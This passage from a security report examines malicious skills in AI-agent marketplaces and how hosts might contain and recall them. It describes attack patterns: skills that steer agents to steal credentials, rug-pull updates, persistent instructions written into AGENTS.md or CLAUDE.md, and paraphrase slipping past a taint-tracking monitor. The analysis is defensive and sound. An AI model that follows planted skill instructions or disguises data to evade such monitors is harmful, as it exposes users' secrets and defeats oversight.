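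Enforcement is also harder for agents than for phones. A phone's operating system can identify which app requested a file. An agent may have three skills in its context when it opens a file, and the host program cannot reliably determine which skill's text led it to do so. The host could allow only actions permitted under all three skills, but many useful combinations of skills would then stop working.

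Alternatively, the host could run each skill in a separate context with its own permissions. The skill format has an optional field for requesting a separate context, but hosts can ignore both that field and the list of permitted tools. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code uses the list when it authorises an action, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, doesn't read it. A developer could therefore test a skill under tight limits in Claude Code and then run it with many more tools in an agent built with the SDK.

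### SkillSec-Eval's runtime test

Badhe and Tiwari tested containment with a monitor that checked every tool call before the agent made it. It compared the call with the skill's permissions and used taint tracking, which labels sensitive data and follows it from step to step, much as SkillDetonate does. The monitor blocked any call that would send labelled data to an untrusted destination.

The attacks called forbidden tools, moved sensitive data to untrusted places, or combined individually harmless skills into a dangerous sequence. The monitor reduced their success rate from 100% to 23%. It stopped 87% of unauthorised operations but tracked sensitive data correctly only 66.67% of the time.

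Tracking failed when the model paraphrased the data. Suppose an agent reads that a company "lost $4.2 million in the third quarter" and writes "last quarter's losses came to just over four million". The new sentence no longer contains the labelled text, so the monitor lets it through. Confidential documents are especially vulnerable to this. A password is easier to track because a paraphrase of it is useless to a thief, although an attacker may find other ways to disguise it.

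If the drop from 100% to 23% applied to real attacks, the attack in the earlier example would be worth $0.115 per machine instead of $0.50, and the threshold would rise from 50,000 machines to about 217,000.

The test is too limited to support that figure for real marketplaces. Badhe and Tiwari don't say how many attacks they ran, and a tracking score of exactly two-thirds could come from very few cases. They also don't report how often the monitor interrupted legitimate work, which matters because a monitor that blocked every call would reduce the attack success rate to zero.

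### Skills that need dangerous access

A skill that deploys software needs cloud credentials and an internet connection, which are also what a credential thief wants. Li and colleagues consider strict sandboxing incompatible with skills such as document tools, which must read and write files anywhere in a project. They instead propose levels of isolation that give each skill only as much freedom as its declared purpose requires, though this would leave the most useful skills with the weakest protection.

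Host programs can still reduce the damage by giving a skill a narrower form of the access it needs. A deployment skill could receive a token that works for one test site and expires after an hour, instead of a permanent key to the company's whole cloud account. Better still, a separate program could hold the token and deploy on the skill's behalf, so that the skill never has the token. A malicious update could still deploy harmful code to the test site, but it couldn't delete the company's databases or use the token a month later.

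These arrangements take effort to set up, and CertiK warns that users often turn off a sandbox that breaks common skills or repeatedly asks for confirmation. They then depend again on scanners and warnings for their safety. Well-chosen default settings may therefore protect more people than the best sandbox an expert could configure.

Many agents read standing instructions at start-up from files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Li and colleagues explain that a malicious skill can write instructions to these files that keep influencing the agent after the user has deleted the skill. The host could make the files read-only and ask before any change. This should cause very little inconvenience, since few skills have a good reason to edit these files.

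### What each kind of recall undoes

People often say that a platform has "taken down" a malicious skill, but this can refer to several different actions.

| Action | What it stops or undoes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting | New users finding the skill on the marketplace | Installed copies, and copies on other sites |
| Blocking new installs | Installations and updates through software that checks with the marketplace | Installed copies, and installations from other sources |
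| Disabling installed copies | Further use of the bad version on every machine that receives the order | Stolen data and changes to other files |
| Rolling back | The malicious changes to the skill's own files | Stolen data, changes to other files, and the publisher's control of future versions |
| Warning users | Nothing directly, but users learn that they need to act | Everything, until users respond |
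| Replacing stolen credentials | Future use of the old passwords and keys | Copied documents, and anything the thief has already done |

Rolling back is most useful after a hijacking, when the older version came from an honest publisher. In a rug pull, the attacker also published the older version. Its files may be harmless, but any live reference in them could still lead to a page the attacker controls. Users of the fake Paperclip skills would have been safer removing them than returning to the 5 July version.

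Someone who changes a password before removing the malicious skill may give the thief the new password too. Zenity Labs advises replacing any credentials the malicious program could have reached unless the user can rule out that it ran.

### What clients can do to installed copies today

ClawHub can prevent new installations, but its published rules don't describe a way to disable existing ones. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that a listing may be held, hidden, quarantined or revoked, all of which make it unavailable for public installation. In OpenClaw's list of scan results, "revoked" means only that a release isn't fully available to install, not that installed copies stop working.

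The OpenClaw agent checks with ClawHub before it installs or updates a community skill. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the agent refuses releases that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. This protects people who haven't yet received the bad version. Refusing a download doesn't change files already on a machine, so anyone who has the bad version keeps running it.

Users can also ask the agent to verify an installed skill against ClawHub's current verdict, and the command reports a failure if ClawHub has since rejected that version. A company could build its own recall system by running this check every hour and removing any skill that failed. OpenClaw doesn't describe the check as automatic. Users remove a skill manually by running a separate ClawHub program and confirming the deletion, and the agent normally detects the removal by its next turn.

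Users can choose an earlier version to install if a skill was published directly on ClawHub, but not if ClawHub copied its listing from skills.sh. OpenClaw installs skills from these copied listings using a specific GitHub snapshot, labels them "Not scanned by ClawHub", and keeps the label through later updates.

OpenClaw has also relaxed one of its warnings. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Skills* said that releases marked as risky required a review, and that an automated command needed explicit acknowledgement to continue. By October, the agent printed a link to the audit and continued.

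Vercel removed the Paperclip listings from skills.sh, but this did not affect copies already on users' machines. Li and colleagues conclude that the skill format has no way to revoke installed copies. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the skills.sh installer could each add a recall feature, but the format gives them no common way to do it. A marketplace could publish a harmless replacement for a malicious plugin, but it would reach only users who had automatic updates turned on.

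### How a client learns about a revocation

In a simple recall system, the marketplace publishes a signed list of hashes of malicious skill versions. Each client (the agent software on a user's machine) regularly downloads the list and disables any skill whose hash appears on it. The signature prevents outsiders from adding or removing entries.

An attacker who controls the victim's network connection can defeat this system without forging anything. If the marketplace adds version 51 to the list at noon on Monday, the attacker could keep sending the client that morning's list, which has a valid signature but doesn't mention version 51. Security engineers call this a freeze attack. The malicious skill might also try to block the connection or edit the client's records, so the check has to run outside the skill's isolated environment.

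The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, counters freeze attacks with signed files that expire. It divides the information among four files:

- The **root** file lists the keys that may sign each of the other files.
- The **targets** file lists the hashes of the software that users may install.
- The **snapshot** file records the current version of the targets file.
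- The **timestamp** file identifies the current snapshot and usually has the shortest life.

Each file has a version number and an expiry date. The client rejects a file if its signature is invalid, its version number is lower than one the client has already accepted, or it has expired.

Suppose the client received a timestamp file valid for 24 hours at 11 a.m. on Monday. An attacker who replays the old files can hide the noon revocation only until 11 a.m. on Tuesday. After that, the client can detect that its information is out of date, but not what it has missed. A shorter expiry would reduce the delay, but the marketplace would have to sign new files more often, and the client's clock would have to be right.

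TUF also limits the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key has to be available to an online server, where an intruder might steal it. The intruder could then make old information look current, but couldn't approve new software. The marketplace can keep the root keys offline, require several people to sign the root file, and use that file to replace the stolen key.

None of this detects a rug pull, because the marketplace would sign version 51 as valid until somebody discovered the attack. TUF controls which files a client may download, but it doesn't stop the client from running software that is already installed. A recall system for skills would have to do that. It would also need an explicit "revoked" status, because a marketplace might remove an old version from the targets file only because nobody needs it any more.

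### When the client can't check

Once a client's information from the marketplace has expired, the client can either stop running skills until it reconnects or keep running them on information that may be out of date. The table compares the two policies for a skill installed on 100,000 machines, with information that expires after a day.

| Situation | Clients that stop | Clients that carry on |
|---|---|---|
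| The marketplace is offline for two days | All 100,000 users lose the skill until service returns | Everyone keeps working |
| An attacker hides a revocation from 500 machines | The malicious skill stops within a day | The 500 machines keep running it |
| A user travels for a week without internet access | The skill stops after the first day | The skill keeps working |

Stopping protects better against the attack but makes the marketplace a new target, because anyone who could keep it offline for long enough could halt work on every machine that depends on it. Carrying on avoids this, but it fails in the situation an attacker would try to create.

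The better policy depends on what the client is about to do. Refusing a new installation does little harm, because the user can try again later. OpenClaw already lets an administrator set an installation policy, and if the policy check itself fails, the installation stops and the user can't force it through. Stopping a skill mid-task is more disruptive. As a compromise, the client could contain the skill by letting it keep running without access to credentials or the network until the next successful check.

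### How many installations faster removal would prevent

A simple estimate shows where delay does the most harm. If r is the number of new installations per day, the number exposed to a malicious version is

exposure = r × (detection time + removal time)

In the Paperclip case, the skills were malicious from 11 July until 2 August, about 22 days. They were removed within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so detection took roughly 21.5 days. The displayed install count rose from 46,600 to about 1.7 million, an average of around 75,000 a day. The table is based on the assumptions that this rate was constant and that the first figure was a running total.

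| Scenario | Detection time | Removal time | Displayed installs exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 21.5 days | 12 hours | 1,650,000 |
| Much faster removal | 21.5 days | 1 hour | 1,616,000 |
| Detection within a week | 7 days | 12 hours | 563,000 |
| Detection as fast as on PyPI | 2 hours | 12 hours | 44,000 |

Cutting removal time from 12 hours to one would have prevented only about 2% of the displayed installs, while finding the attack within a week would have prevented about two-thirds. Double counting in the displayed installs doesn't affect this comparison as long as it was equally common throughout.

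Faster removal helps much more when detection is fast. In the last row, removal takes up 12 of the 14 hours. The fake Browser Use package on PyPI may be an example of slow removal after detection, since downloads continued long after the first reports.

The formula leaves out people who installed the skill while it was harmless and then received the malicious update. If they update automatically, all of them may be exposed on the first day, before anyone can delist the skill. The formula also doesn't count how long each copy stays installed. Suppose 1,000 machines a day install a malicious skill for 22 days before the marketplace removes it. By then, the copies have been on users' machines for about 242,000 days in total. If owners take another 30 days on average to delete them, the 22,000 copies add 660,000 more. A recall that disabled 90% of the copies after one day would cut that 660,000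 to about 86,000.

A credential stealer may do no further harm on most of those extra days, because it needs only one successful run. Recall would mainly protect machines where the malicious instructions hadn't yet run. The Paperclip case may have involved many such machines, because agents didn't always need the harmful guide.

Li and colleagues argue from this case that response time is no longer the main constraint, because no one can remove installed copies remotely. They state that copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines after the takedown. Zenity, which investigated the campaign, says only that copies may remain. Users had to find and delete any remaining copies by hand.

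### Who should hold the off switch

A marketplace that could disable a skill on 100,000 machines would have considerable power over users and publishers. It could disable a skill by mistake, under pressure from a government that disliked it, or to favour its own products over a competitor's. An intruder who stole the signing key could disable a company's security tools just before attacking it.

The marketplace is still the obvious first candidate to decide on a recall, because it receives the reports and knows which versions it has distributed. The agent's maker can recall more skills, because its software runs them from every source, but it may compete with some of their publishers. On company machines, the employer has the best claim to decide, because it bears most of the loss from a wrong decision. People using their own computers can reasonably expect to make the final decision, though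 some would keep a malicious skill running because they needed it right away.

These claims can be compatible if the marketplace issues the revocation and the client's owner decides in advance how the client will respond. A company might have its machines obey every revocation immediately. An individual might accept the same default but keep the right to override a revocation after a clear warning.

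Technical limits can make the switch less dangerous. It should be able to stop a version but not install a replacement, because anyone who stole a switch that could install code could carry out a rug pull on every skill in the marketplace. Each order should name one hash, so it can't affect other versions by accident. It could require signatures from two separate organisations, and a public log of every order would let outsiders notice political or commercial misuse. The client should keep the disabled files, which investigators may need.

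A scanner shouldn't be able to operate the switch by itself. Even at SkillDetonate's 2% false-alarm rate, automatic action would disable about 200 of every 10,000 harmless skills, and each might have thousands of users. A reviewer can check the evidence in minutes when the harm is as obvious as a stolen password. In urgent cases, the marketplace could suspend a skill for a day or two and let the suspension lapse unless a reviewer confirmed it.

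Users also need to know what happened. OpenClaw's *Security* promises public disclosure of vulnerabilities in the ClawHub service if they have harmed users or if users need to take action, such as replacing credentials. This covers faults in ClawHub itself, so it may not apply when a publisher turns malicious while the service works as intended. A public notice might also never reach the people who installed the skill. A message inside the agent would be more likely to reach them. To be useful, it would need to show which version was malicious, when it ran on that machine and what it could have read.

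### What an appeal would look like

ClawHub already has parts of an appeals process. When a scanner flags a version as malicious, its publisher can download the stored results, correct the problem and upload a new version. Banned publishers can request a review through a form, and moderators can lift a hold if they confirm a false alarm. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. A strong signal can lead to an automatic warning, and then to automatic action against the account if the signal persists past a deadline.

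Remote disabling would need stronger protection for publishers, because it interrupts work in progress. The publisher should receive the hash of the disabled version, the reason and enough evidence to answer the charge. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear any appeal within a fixed time, perhaps three days. Users should be able to appeal too, since a hospital or a small business may depend on a skill whose publisher has stopped responding.

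Attackers will use the same appeals process, and a marketplace that explained exactly how it had detected a malicious skill could help the publisher hide the next one. It may therefore have to show some evidence only to an independent reviewer. While an appeal is pending, the version should stay disabled if there is good evidence of credential theft, because it is easier to compensate an honest publisher for lost days than users for thousands of stolen passwords. For a disputed case of biased advice, a warning might be enough until the reviewer decides.

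The marketplace should decide separately whether to disable a version and whether to suspend the account that published it. If the publisher proves that an intruder released version 51, the marketplace can return the account to the publisher and keep version 51 disabled on every machine.
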